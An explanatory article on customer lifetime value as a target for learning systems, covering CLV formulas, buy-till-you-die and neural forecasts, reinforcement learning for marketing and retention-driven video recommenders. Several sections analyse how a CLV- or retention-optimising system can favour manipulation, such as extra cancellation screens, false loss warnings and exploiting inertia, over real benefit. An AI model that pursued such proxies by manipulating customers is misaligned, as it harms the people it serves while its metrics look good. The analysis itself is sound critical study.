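# Customer lifetime value as a target for AI systems: when it rewards benefit and when it rewards manipulation

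## What is customer lifetime value, and what does it leave out?

Customer lifetime value (CLV) is the discounted profit that a firm expects from one customer over the whole relationship. Firms use it to decide how much to spend on winning customers and who should be offered a discount. Increasingly, they also use learning systems to raise it by choosing prices, messages or recommendations. This goal is a problem because two very different customers can have the same CLV. For example, one subscriber to a film service might watch something every week and miss it if it were gone, while another stopped watching in March but never got round to cancelling, or gave up partway through the cancellation process. If both pay $15 a month and are equally likely to pay again next month, they look the same in the firm's accounts.

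### The formula

The simplest version needs only three numbers. The margin m is what a customer pays in each period minus what it costs the firm to serve them. The retention rate r is the share of customers who stay from one period to the next; the share who leave is churn. The discount factor γ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now, a little under one because later money is worth less. A new customer pays m at once. With probability r they are still there in the next period, so that second payment is worth γrm today, the third is worth (γr)²m, and so on. The payments form a geometric series:

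CLV = m + m(γr) + m(γr)² + … = m / (1 − γr)

In the 2013 textbook *Segmentation and Lifetime Value Models Using SAS*, Malthouse derives the same result in the form m(1 + d)/(1 + d − r), where d is the discount rate and γ = 1/(1 + d).

With a margin of $10 a month and a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a customer is worth 10/(1 − 0.9405), or about $168, at a monthly retention rate of 0.95, and about $252 at 0.97. The two extra points of retention raise the customer's value by half because the expected number of payments goes from 20 to about 33. To get the same gain from price alone, the firm would have to raise its margin from $10 to $15 without lowering retention. Each further point of retention is also worth more than the last. Going from 0.95 to 0.96 adds about $34, while going from 0.97 to 0.98 adds about $84. The calculation is the same however the firm raises retention, whether by hiring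 better support staff or by adding four screens to the cancellation page.

Malthouse lists what the formula assumes: retention is constant over time and the same for every customer, the margin does not depend on when a customer leaves, and cancelling in one period is independent of cancelling in any other. Real customers differ, which makes a retention rate harder to interpret. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, constructed an example with 10,000 customers, a third of whom renew each year with a constant probability of 0.9 and two thirds with a constant probability of 0.5. The group's renewal rate still climbs from 63% at the first renewal to 80% at the fourth, because the customers most likely to leave go first. A manager who saw only the rising rate might wrongly conclude that customers were becoming more attached to the service. For the same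 reason, the textbook method, which uses a single retention rate, undervalues the example firm's whole customer base by 38%.

### Why firms adopted it

Direct marketers, who sell by catalogue, post or telephone and keep a record of every order, were early users of CLV. Chief Marketer's *Lifetime Value Redux*, a trade-press reply to a quarrel over who invented the idea, calls it obvious to people in that business and says it existed long before any books about it. Berger and Nasr (1998), in *Customer lifetime value*, described it as a mainstay of direct response marketing but complained that the literature offered isolated numerical examples and little general modelling. *Modeling Customer Lifetime Value*, a 2006 review, describes the purpose of marketing in an economy of services and long relationships as maximising CLV and customer equity, the sum of the lifetime values of all a firm's customers.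 By then, CLV had become a target as well as a way to judge whether a mailing had paid for itself.

CLV is appealing partly because it sets a ceiling on what a firm should pay to acquire a customer. Malthouse gives the example of a mobile phone company that spends $400 to sign up a customer and supply a handset, then earns $50 a month. Whether that is a good investment depends on how long the customer stays. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a break-even monthly retention rate of about 88%.

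CLV also discourages short-term selling. Suppose a pushy add-on brings in an extra $30 today from the $10-a-month customer, but the annoyance lowers monthly retention from 0.95 to 0.90. Lifetime value falls from $168 to about $92, so the firm loses $76 to gain $30. Judging a sales team on CLV instead of quarterly results would therefore stop it from making the sale. The main argument that CLV serves customers is that a firm counting years of future payments has a reason not to cheat anyone this month, provided that the cheated customer would notice and could leave.

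### Revenue, engagement and customer welfare

CLV is easy to confuse with revenue and engagement. Revenue is what a customer pays before the firm subtracts its costs, so a shopper who orders a lot and returns most of it may generate high sales but a negative CLV. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. How closely it follows CLV depends on how the firm earns its money. If the firm sells advertising, more use means more advertisements to sell, and even people who never pay the firm can have a lifetime value (Meta's internal figure of about $270 for a 13-year-old is an example). If the firm charges a flat subscription, more engagement can mean lower CLV, because heavy users cost more to serve but pay the same fee as subscribers who have forgotten the service and never use it.

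Marketing definitions of customer lifetime value (CLV) leave out customer welfare, which is how well off the customer is, by a judgement they would stand by when informed and free to leave. Singh and Jain (2013), in *Measuring Customer Lifetime Value*, compared several definitions and preferred one that counts the firm's expected benefits from a customer, such as gross margin and word-of-mouth, less the burdens. Their chart of the factors behind CLV includes the length of the relationship, the timing of purchases, returns, marketing activity, the discount rate and various costs, but not what the customer gets out of it. They also observe that in subscription businesses a longer relationship means a higher CLV, so these firms concentrate on retention.

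CLV leaves out how much the customer gains or loses. Suppose the film service charges $15 a month and spends $5 serving each subscriber, which gives the $10 margin from before. The weekly viewer gets $20 worth of enjoyment a month, for a net gain of $5, while the lapsed subscriber gets nothing and loses $15. At a retention rate of 0.95, each makes 20 payments on average, so before discounting the viewer gains $100 and the lapsed subscriber loses $300. Both have a CLV of $168. Higher retention increases both the gain and the loss. At a rate of 0.97, the viewer gains about $167 and the lapsed subscriber loses $500.

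Customer lifetime value counts the price a customer pays as a gain to the firm, although it is a cost to the customer. Several other things that matter to the customer affect customer lifetime value only indirectly, or not at all.

| | Effect on CLV | Effect on customer welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Raises it, while the customer stays | Lowers it |
| Benefit from the product | None, except through retention | Raises it |
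| Time and effort needed to leave | Can raise it, through retention | Lowers it |
| Regret | None, unless the customer leaves | Lowers it |
| Harm outside the transaction, such as lost sleep or debts elsewhere | None, unless the customer leaves or can no longer pay | Lowers it |

If customers reviewed each renewal and could cancel easily, CLV would reflect their benefit through the retention rate r. People who got less than they paid for would leave, so a high r would be evidence of good service. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) tests whether subscribers do review their renewals, using transactions from a large American payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber typically has to give the seller new details, so a payment that would have renewed automatically now requires a decision. Across ten large subscription services, retention fell by an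 average of 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

From this pattern they estimated how much sellers earn from inertia. If the cause is inattention, inertia raises revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to 230% across the ten services. If the cause is the trouble of cancelling, the average is about 120%. They cannot separate the two causes with their data. They also treat prices and the initial pool of subscribers as fixed, and the effect would be smaller if people foresaw their own inertia when they signed up. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, concluded that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, and added that it is unclear how bad this is. The spread across services seems the more useful result, because it means that retention at some firms is a fair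 guide to whether customers still want the product, while at others it is close to worthless.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and a firm that wants satisfied customers may use retention. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for the measure itself. When a firm isn't trying to raise retention directly, most of the variation in retention may well come from the quality of the service. Once the firm does try, it can also use any other cause of retention, some of which cost little to use.

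Suppose that a better film catalogue would cost $40 per customer over the relationship and raise monthly retention from 0.95 to 0.97, adding $84 of lifetime value for a net gain of $44. Suppose also that extra cancellation screens would raise retention by the same amount for almost nothing. A system that ranks the options by CLV will choose the screens, even if nobody at the firm wants to obstruct customers. Retention will then be as high as it would have been with the better catalogue, so the firm can no longer use it to judge the catalogue's quality.

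*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) connects the law to learning systems. Designers can often measure what is good for a user only through proxies, and a system may learn to obtain the feedback that raises its reward without making the user any better off. For a firm's owners, CLV is hardly a proxy, since it estimates the profit they are after, but it becomes one when someone reads it as a sign that customers are doing well. A system designed to raise CLV by increasing engagement can therefore fail the firm, while a system that does raise CLV can do exactly what the firm wanted and still fail the customer. Measuring CLV more accurately helps only with the first problem.

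### Manipulation and persuasion

A firm can raise CLV at the customer's expense without manipulating them. An openly announced price rise, for example, costs the customer money but leaves their judgement intact. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, typically covertly, whereas persuasion gives the person something to weigh. An email about three new films that a subscriber might like is persuasion. A false warning that their saved list is about to vanish is manipulation, because it exploits their fear of loss.

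Carroll and colleagues examine manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. One way to test for an incentive to influence people is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. When CLV is the reward, there is always such a path, because the formula includes the customer's decision to stay. But there is also such a path for a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, and that program would be useless if it had no incentive to change what pupils believe. An incentive to influence people is therefore a reason to look closely at a system, but it doesn't establish that the system is manipulative.

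A system intends a behaviour, in the sense used here, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. This does not imply consciousness or relieve designers of responsibility. The definition separates a systematic pattern from a single accident during trial and error, though researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Harm is also hard to measure. One proposal is to compare the person with how well off they would have been without the system's action, but people change anyway, and the choice of baseline is itself a value judgement. Harm is also not always present. For example, a form that makes organ donation the default works through inertia, and many people think it is a good thing.

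Covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is the main feature that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also bases its definition on concealment, saying that an AI system manipulates a user when it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

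The cancellation screens show why the boundary between manipulation and coercion is disputed. A customer clicking through six of them can see what the firm is doing and does not assent, so by the test of awareness this is coercion. But Carroll and colleagues cite another definition, under which coercion means leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and this customer can still cancel with enough patience. They also classify subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel as deceptive design, meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they did not intend, and they describe such practices as deceptive or manipulative. Covertness is therefore best treated as a usual sign of manipulation, not a requirement. Even a broad definition of manipulation does not easily cover the subscriber who stopped watching in March, because a firm that keeps collecting $15 a month and leaves that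 person alone sends no message and plants no false belief.

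## How do firms predict what a customer will be worth?

A film service can measure its retention rate because subscribers have to cancel before they stop paying. Most shops aren't told when a customer leaves. A customer who hasn't bought anything for two months may have switched to a competitor or may not need anything yet, and the shop's records look the same in both cases. Marketing researchers call this a non-contractual setting. To forecast CLV in this setting, a firm first has to estimate whether an inactive customer has left.

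### Buy-till-you-die models

The classic tools for predicting a customer's worth are "buy till you die" models, in which a customer buys at random intervals for a while and then stops for good without telling the firm. Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo proposed the best known of them, the Pareto/NBD model, in 1987. It gives each customer their own purchase rate and dropout rate, and assumes both rates vary across customers in a pattern the firm can estimate from its whole customer base. These assumptions lead to the two distributions in the model's name, a Pareto distribution for how long customers last and a negative binomial distribution (NBD) for how many purchases they make while active.

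The Pareto/NBD model is hard to compute, so Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003), in *"Counting Your Customers" the Easy Way*, proposed a similar model that runs in Excel, the beta-geometric/NBD (BG/NBD) model. Under Pareto/NBD a customer can drop out at any moment, whereas under BG/NBD a customer can drop out only immediately after a purchase, with a probability q that is specific to that customer. Both models need only three facts about each customer: the number of repeat purchases x, the time t from the first purchase to the last, and the time T from the first purchase to the end of the record.

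Suppose the firm somehow knew a customer's purchase rate λ and dropout probability q. After s weeks of silence, the BG/NBD probability that the customer is still active would be

P(active) = (1 − q)e^(−λs) / [q + (1 − q)e^(−λs)]

The numerator is the probability that the customer stayed after the last purchase and then happened to buy nothing for s weeks. The denominator adds the probability that the customer left. With q = 0.1, someone who usually buys every week has a 14% chance of still being active after four weeks without a purchase, compared with 86% for someone who usually buys every ten weeks.

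In practice the firm doesn't know λ and q for any one person, because two or three purchases reveal little about either. The BG/NBD model therefore combines the person's history with the spread of both traits across all customers. Four numbers describe that spread: k and α for the purchase rates, and a and b for the dropout probabilities. The firm chooses the values that make the histories of all its customers most probable. For a customer with at least one repeat purchase, the formula becomes

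P(active) = 1 / (1 + [a/(b + x − 1)] × [(α + T)/(α + t)]^(k + x))

The first bracket is the odds that the customer left straight after the last purchase, before accounting for the silence since. These odds fall as x grows, because a frequent buyer has already passed up many chances to leave. The second bracket raises the odds as the time since the last purchase grows.

Fader and colleagues fitted the model to 2,357 customers of CDNOW, an online music shop, and got k = 0.243, α = 4.414, a = 0.793 and b = 2.426, with time in weeks. These values imply an average purchase rate of about one every 18 weeks and an average dropout probability of about one in four. The first customer in the file made two repeat purchases, the second at t = 30.43, and the record ends at T = 38.86. The odds that this customer left straight after the second repeat purchase start at 0.793/3.426, or about 0.231. Eight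 weeks without another purchase multiply those odds by (43.274/34.844)^2.243, or about 1.63, raising them to 0.376. The probability that the customer is still active is therefore 1/1.376, or about 0.73. Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) later calculated, in *Implementing the BG/NBD Model for Customer Base Analysis in Excel*, that the same customer should make 1.2 purchases over the following 39 weeks.

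A longer record of purchases can lower the probability that a customer is still active. BTYD's *BG/NBD P(Alive)*, a manual page for a statistics package, calls this the "increasing frequency paradox". Another CDNOW customer made seven repeat purchases and then none for nine weeks, and the formula gives 0.64. If the last purchase was in week 30 of a 39-week record, the probability falls from 0.71 for a customer with five repeat purchases to 0.20 for one with twenty, because nine weeks is a long gap for someone who used to buy every ten days. PyMC-Marketing's *BG/NBD Model*, a software tutorial that uses the same data, warns users to keep the fast drop in mind when they interpret the results. A firm that contacts customers as soon as their probability falls will contact its most frequent buyers first.

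Fader and colleagues tested both models on the 39 weeks after the period used to fit them. The BG/NBD forecast of total purchases was 4% too low, and the Pareto/NBD forecast was 2% too low. The 1,411 customers who had never made a repeat purchase were a harder test. The BG/NBD model counts all of them as active, because it assumes nobody can leave before a repeat purchase. It still predicted 0.23 purchases per customer, close to the actual 0.24, because it treated them as very slow buyers. Pareto/NBD predicted 0.14. A model can therefore forecast purchases well even if it poorly estimates the probability that any given customer is active.

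The firm converts expected purchases into money by multiplying their number, discounted for time, by the customer's expected spending per purchase. The first CDNOW customer spent about $22 an order, so 1.2 orders would bring in about $27 before discounting and costs. In practice, a second model estimates spending per purchase, adjusting the $22 towards the average for all customers because two orders are little evidence. According to *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), these models remain popular because they need only a log of dates and amounts and forecast reliably even over periods longer than the data cover.

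### Neural networks for new customers

A buy-till-you-die model can't tell new customers apart, since they all have the same history of a single purchase. But a firm that pays for advertising wants to know early which new customers were worth the money. In the Google paper *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Miao (2019) predicted later spending with a neural network that used details of the first purchase and could also use information customers gave when they signed up. They also questioned the older models' practice of multiplying the expected number of purchases by the expected spending per purchase, because people who buy often may spend less each time.

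To train such a network, the firm needs a loss, which is a formula for how bad each wrong prediction is. The usual choice, squared error, works badly for customer spending because a few extreme customers dominate the training. Suppose the network predicts $100 for two customers, and one spends $20 while the other spends $10,000. The second mistake counts about 15,000 times as much as the first. If the firm applies squared error to the logarithms of spending instead, the second mistake counts only about eight times as much. But zero has no logarithm, so the firm can't do this directly for customers who never come back, and they are the majority in a typical customer file.

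The zero-inflated lognormal loss deals with both problems by giving the network three outputs. One is p, the probability that the customer buys again. The other two describe how much a returning customer spends: the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The loss penalises a wrong p for every customer, and a wrong amount only for those who did return. The expected value of a customer is then

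E = p · exp(μ + σ²/2)

With p = 0.1, μ = 4 and σ = 1, the forecast is 0.1 × e^4.5, or about $9. Few such customers spend close to $9. Nine in ten spend nothing, and half of the rest spend more than e^4, or about $55. Those who return spend about $90 on average because a few spend far more than $55. If σ were 1.5, the forecast would rise to about $17, even though the chance of returning and the $55 median would stay the same. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on the network's estimate of how much the rare big spenders will spend.

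Wang and colleagues tested the loss on shopping records from 20 companies, predicting each customer's spending in the year after a first purchase. They measured how well the predicted ranking of customers matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With a neural network, the new loss improved this score by an average of 48% over squared error. With the new loss, switching from a simple linear model to the neural network improved the score by only about 2%, so most of the gain came from describing the spending data properly. Even the best version scored only between 0.30 and 0.46, depending on the company, so the forecasts were useful for sorting large groups but often wrong about individuals.

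### Platforms and sequence models

*Billion-user Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 320 million daily users in November 2021, forecasts its users' value. The system uses a new user's first seven days in the app to predict their value over the next 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Since a user's value over 90 days can't be less than over 30, each shorter forecast feeds into the next longer one, and training penalises any longer forecast that is lower than a shorter one. The lognormal curve fitted Kuaishou's users poorly, so the system instead sorts each user into a range of values, then into a narrower band within that range, and finally estimates a position within the band.

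Li and colleagues define lifetime value as the total revenue a user brings in, but in their main tests, which used data on 180 million new users, they predicted the number of days each user was active. A firm that ranks people by this number is ranking them by engagement rather than revenue.

Newer systems use more of each customer's history. Many use a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It learns which events in a sequence help to predict later ones. *HT-GNN* (2026), a model for the advertising business of the Chinese search company Baidu, uses a transformer to process 35 types of behaviour sequence that record how users interact with advertisements in their feeds. *TTF* (2025) presents a forecasting system for the short-video app Douyin.

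The Marketing Science Institute's *Your CLV Model Is Blind to Marketing* (2026) summarises a test at one health and wellness firm that sells directly to consumers. A transformer that included emails, promotions and other marketing contacts had a 22% smaller error in its 12-month forecasts than a model based on purchases alone. The two models differed in both data and type, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the transformer. *CLVAE* (2026) cautions that transformers need considerably more tuning and checking, and that a sequence model may mainly fit noise when there is little data. The basic version of its own model is a neural extension of Pareto/NBD and still reduces each customer's history to four numbers. For a shop that knows only when people bought and how much they paid, the old models are probably still the sensible place to start.

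### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast affects customers only when the firm acts on it. In the simplest case, the firm compares the forecast with a cost. Wang and colleagues also tested their model on the records of a charity that sent letters to lapsed donors at $0.68 each. The rule was to write to anyone whose expected donation was more than $0.68. About 95% of these donors gave nothing, but the best of 50 training runs would have made a profit of $15,498, compared with $14,712 for the winner of a 1998 competition on the same data. Picking the best of 50 runs overstates the model's performance, so the higher profit is weak evidence that the model is better than the 1998 winner. The example still shows how a firm can profit from forecasts that are wrong about nearly everyone.

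Firms also use predicted value to decide whom to advertise to and how much to pay. Many online advertisements are sold by auction, one viewer at a time. In value-based bidding, an advertiser bids more for viewers with a higher predicted value. If two people each have a 1% chance of signing up, and their predicted values are $9 and $90, the advertiser can afford to pay up to 9 cents to reach the first and 90 cents to reach the second. Kuaishou tested a related method when it advertised for new users. It predicted each person's value over 30 days and showed advertisements to those with the highest predicted return on the money spent. Its new model raised the actual return by 11.9% after 7 days and 14.7% after 30, compared with a model that used the zero-inflated lognormal loss. The company did not disclose the returns themselves, so the gain in money is unknown.

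Firms can also use the forecast to decide how well to treat existing customers. Wang and colleagues list exclusive deals and "white glove" service among the uses of a high score, and Meierer and colleagues mention spending less on unprofitable customers. A call centre, for example, could use the score to decide how long each caller waits. Libai, Bart and colleagues argue in *Brave New World* that better CLV prediction will lead to an "inexorable rise" in this kind of tiered treatment. They offer this prediction as critical analysis, not as a measure of how many firms already do it.

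A high score doesn't always bring better treatment. At the health and wellness firm, promotions raised the value of most customers but slightly reduced the value of the best ones, who would probably have paid full price anyway. The model helped the firm decide whom not to offer a discount, so its keenest customers could end up paying more than people who cared less about the product.

When a firm decides which customers to try to keep, it has to consider how likely each one is to leave as well as how much each is worth. The expected loss is $20 for a customer worth $400 with a 5% chance of leaving, and $50 for one worth $100 with a 50% chance. The second looks more urgent, but expected loss doesn't measure whether a discount would change the customer's mind. Uplift models try to estimate that.

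### When a few customers carry most of the value

A firm with 10,000 customers who all fit the earlier example (p = 0.1, μ = 4 and σ = 1) expects about $90,000 from them in total. About 9,000 will spend nothing, and the top 100 will spend about $35,000, or $350 each on average. So 1% of the customers provide 39% of the revenue. If σ were 1.5, they would provide 59%.

This gives the firm a strong reason to find those 100 people and build its service around them. A product change that makes each of them spend 10% more brings in $3,500. The firm would still gain overall if the same change drove away 300 of the other 9,900 customers, who are worth less than $6 each on average. Training a model to minimise prediction error does not in itself favour the big spenders, but a manager who ranks projects by their effect on total CLV will keep choosing the ones aimed at them. Whether that is good for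 the big spenders depends on why they spend so much.

### Past policies and unknown reasons

A CLV forecast depends on how the firm treated its customers while it was collecting the data. Fader and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes future marketing will be much like past marketing. Suppose the film service with the extra cancellation screens trained a model while the screens were in place. The model would value each subscriber at $252. If the firm then removed the screens, the true value would go back to $168, and the forecast would be 50% too high. Until then the forecast would look accurate, and the firm could easily mistake the effect of the screens for loyalty.

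Tiered treatment can also make a forecast come true. If customers with low scores wait longer for help, more of them will leave, and the next model, trained on their departures, will predict low value for similar customers. The firm may never find out how long they would have stayed with decent service.

Adding marketing data to the model helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. Meierer and colleagues write that models which include promotions let a firm infer how much its marketing adds. But Fader and colleagues caution that if a firm has been sending promotions to people it selected for their past purchases, the model may credit the promotions with spending that would have happened anyway. The Marketing Science Institute similarly warns that a transformer's internal weights can show which contacts tend to come before high spending but can't prove that those contacts caused it. To measure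 a promotion's effect, a firm has to withhold it from some customers at random and compare the two groups.

The forecast also doesn't explain why someone will spend. Li and colleagues illustrate their input data with a user who spent 13, 7, 70, 23, 44, 12 and 9 minutes in the app on seven successive days. The 70 minutes could have been a pleasant evening or a sleepless night. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two, and the model can predict how often the user will return without that information. *A Simplified and Numerically Stable Approach to the BG/NBD Churn Prediction model* (2025) suggests trying the BG/NBD model in online gambling, where the problem is more serious because a customer who bets often may be enjoying a hobby or losing control.

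Shop customers who lose interest can simply stop buying, and the forecast of their value falls the longer they go without buying. When a subscription renews automatically, people who lose interest keep paying until they cancel, so payment records alone can't distinguish them from people who watch every week. Viewing records could, but the model would be trained to use them only to predict profit. If people who have forgotten about the service cancel less often than people who are still deciding what to watch, the model will learn to give the forgetful ones higher scores.

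## How do learning systems choose actions that raise lifetime value?

A forecast estimates what a customer will be worth if the firm carries on as before. To raise that value, the firm has to compare the effects of treating the same customer in different ways, including effects that appear only months later. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for such problems. It uses trial and feedback to train a policy to maximize total reward over time. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the firm knows about a customer.

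### Customers as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process. At each step, the customer's state is everything the firm knows that helps predict their future behavior, such as when they last bought and how many emails it has sent them. The firm takes an action, which may be an offer, a message, a price or a recommendation. Its reward is the margin it earns in that period. The customer then stays, lapses or returns, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action.

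Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted profit from a customer in state s if the firm takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected margin this period, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the customer moves to state s′. The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ the firm can take in each. A customer's value is therefore this period's expected margin plus the expected discounted value of their next state. In *Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tkachenko (2015) pointed out that when the reward is money, Q is the customer's remaining CLV. If the firm has only one action and customers who leave never return, the equation reduces to the simple formula m / (1 − γr).

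Suppose a shop can promote its goods heavily or lightly. Heavy promotion earns $3 a period from each customer and keeps 80% of them for the next period. Light promotion earns $2 and keeps 90%. A learner that counts only the current period picks heavy promotion. With γ = 0.95, the lifetime values are

heavy: 3 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) = $12.50

light: 2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ $13.79

Even one period of heavy promotion lowers the customer's lifetime value. If the shop promotes heavily once and lightly from then on, the customer is worth 3 + 0.76 × 13.79, or about $13.48, compared with $13.79 under light promotion throughout. The shop gains an extra dollar today but loses $1.31 in later business.

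Which policy a system prefers depends on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts reward. Heavy promotion stays ahead on cumulative profit for thirteen periods, and light promotion overtakes it in the fourteenth. If a period is a month, a year-long trial would favour the wrong policy. The discount factor, γ, matters just as much. At γ = 0.9, the value Tkachenko used in his experiments, heavy promotion comes out ahead, $10.71 to $10.53. Engineers often set γ to whatever makes training work best, but that choice also determines how much a customer's future counts.

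As with the pushy add-on, a long horizon can give the firm a reason to treat people better. *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (Hallak, Mansour and Yom-Tov, 2017) gives the example of recommending a weight-loss app. The user might well accept it, but an insulted user might stop using the service. Under the heading "self preservation", the paper also lists recommendations that a long-horizon system would avoid because they lead users away, including a competitor's product and films that motivate people to do sports. Like the simple formula, the equation gives the same credit to an action that makes leaving harder as to one that makes staying worthwhile.

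In *Economic Recommender Systems*, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) review 135 papers on recommenders that pursue profit directly, and list long-term value as one of five approaches. They warn that algorithms built around the firm's goals may not recommend what is best for users, and that manipulative or irrelevant recommendations can destroy trust and drive customers away. A long-horizon learner would count those departures as a loss if its data showed them.

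### Learning from customer records

In practice, the shop doesn't know the retention rates in advance. Q-learning, a common RL method, starts with guesses and corrects them after each observed step. Suppose the current estimate for both kinds of promotion is $12, and the shop moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new piece of evidence. A customer gets a light promotion, brings in $2 and stays. The evidence is 2 + 0.95 × 12, or $13.40, so the estimate for light promotion rises to $12.14. If the customer had left, the evidence would have been $2, and the estimate would have fallen to $11. Over many customers, the estimates settle near the true values, as long as the shop keeps trying both actions.

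In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013) presented a method for firms that deal with many customers at once and can't wait for each relationship to end before learning from it. The method updates its estimates from unfinished relationships, so one customer's reaction to an email can affect what the next customer receives. They tested it on simulated website and email campaigns generated from 300,000 customer records. They name revenue, customer satisfaction and customer loyalty as possible objectives. The firm chooses the objective, since the method can work with any reward the firm can measure.

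Tkachenko replaced the table of estimates with a deep neural network, which can handle far more states. He trained it on the veterans' charity mailings from the 1998 competition, which covered 95,412 donors and 23 mailing periods. The state recorded how recently, how often and how much the person had given, and how recently and how often the charity had written to them. The actions were eleven types of mailing or no mailing. When the charity's actual choice matched the network's recommendation, 30.9% of donors responded, compared with 11.8% when it didn't.

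Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, called the test behind this apparently large improvement "fundamentally flawed". It measured immediate donations, although the method was meant to raise long-term ones. It also did not separate the effect of a mailing from the recipient's generosity. A useless model could score well by choosing the same mailings as the charity for generous donors and different ones for everyone else. The charity also appears to have sent the same mailing to every donor in each period, so the records contain almost no cases of similar people getting different letters at the same time.

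Li and colleagues instead built a simulator from the data and let competing models choose mailings in it. When the training data included varied mailings, a deep Q-network earned $9.14 per step, compared with $8.10 for a similar network that predicted only the immediate donation. When the training data followed the charity's real choices, every model did worse, and the RL models fell behind those that predicted only the immediate donation. Errors in estimating a letter's effect add up when a model projects far into the future. The simulator has a related weakness because it learned how donors respond from the same records, which lack varied mailings.

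### Testing a policy before using it

A firm may not want to try an unproven policy on real customers. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records of what customers did under an old one. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied it to offers on two banks' websites in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (2015).

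The main tool for estimating how a new policy would perform, using data from an old one, is importance sampling. It gives more weight to customers whom the old policy treated as the new one would. Suppose the old policy picked one of seven offers at random, and the new one picks its top-ranked offer 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other six. A customer who saw the top-ranked offer gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ (1/7), or 6.3, and a customer who saw any other offer gets about 0.12. The weighted average of the customers' rewards equals, in expectation, the average reward under the new policy.

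The weights multiply over repeated visits. Someone who visited ten times and saw the favourite every time would get a weight of 6.3¹⁰, or about 98 million, and could outweigh everyone else in the sample, so evaluation becomes less reliable as the number of visits grows. To guard against lucky results, Theocharous and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the new policy's performance and compared it with a baseline. A firm could require 95% confidence that the new policy is better before using it on its website.

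A study using banks' records compared two measures of success, clicks per visit and clicks per visitor. In its example, a pushy policy gets one click from every two visits, and nobody returns, so it gets 0.5 clicks on either measure. A patient policy gets six clicks from 17 visits by four people, which is only 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. On the banks' records, the policy trained for immediate clicks did best per visit, while the policy trained on the whole sequence of visits did best per visitor. The study called clicks per visitor "life-time value", although the measure includes neither money nor the benefit to the customer. Only about 5% of visits were return visits, so the data contained little long-term behaviour to learn from.

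Another obstacle, which Hallak and colleagues describe, is that importance sampling requires the probability that the old policy would take each action, and a firm often doesn't know it. Its past recommendations may have come from several systems at once, with fixed rules that sometimes overrode them.

### Video feeds

When a video site recommends a whole list at a time, each possible list is a separate action, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed SlateQ, a method that avoids comparing whole lists. It estimates the long-term value of each video if the user clicks on it, multiplies that by the probability of a click given the rest of the list, and adds up the results. The calculation relies on assumptions about how people choose from a list.

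The Google team tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage for three weeks. In the ranking formula, they replaced each video's expected immediate engagement with its expected engagement over the following days, up to a fixed limit. Sessions had significantly more engagement time than under the existing system. In a separate simulation, the long-horizon policies also recommended much better documents, but the simulator was designed so that good documents lengthened users' sessions, which aligned the interests of the user and the system. In this work, "LTV" means long-term engagement. Ie and colleagues note that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime, often cause problems for any RL method.

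Kuaishou, the short-video company, tried to optimise retention more directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to minimise the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again, summed over future sessions with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per session. For each video, other models predict whether the user will watch, like, share or follow. The policy weights eight such predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals.

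Retention is a difficult reward for three reasons. Much of it depends on things other than the recommendations, such as news events and weekends. Heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, so they can dominate the training. And users return hours or days later, with no sign of which video brought them back. To reduce the noise, Cai and colleagues divided each return time by a predicted one. They also trained separate policies for more and less active users. To deal with the delay, they added an immediate reward for watch time, likes, comments, follows and shares, so the system was also trained to increase watch time.

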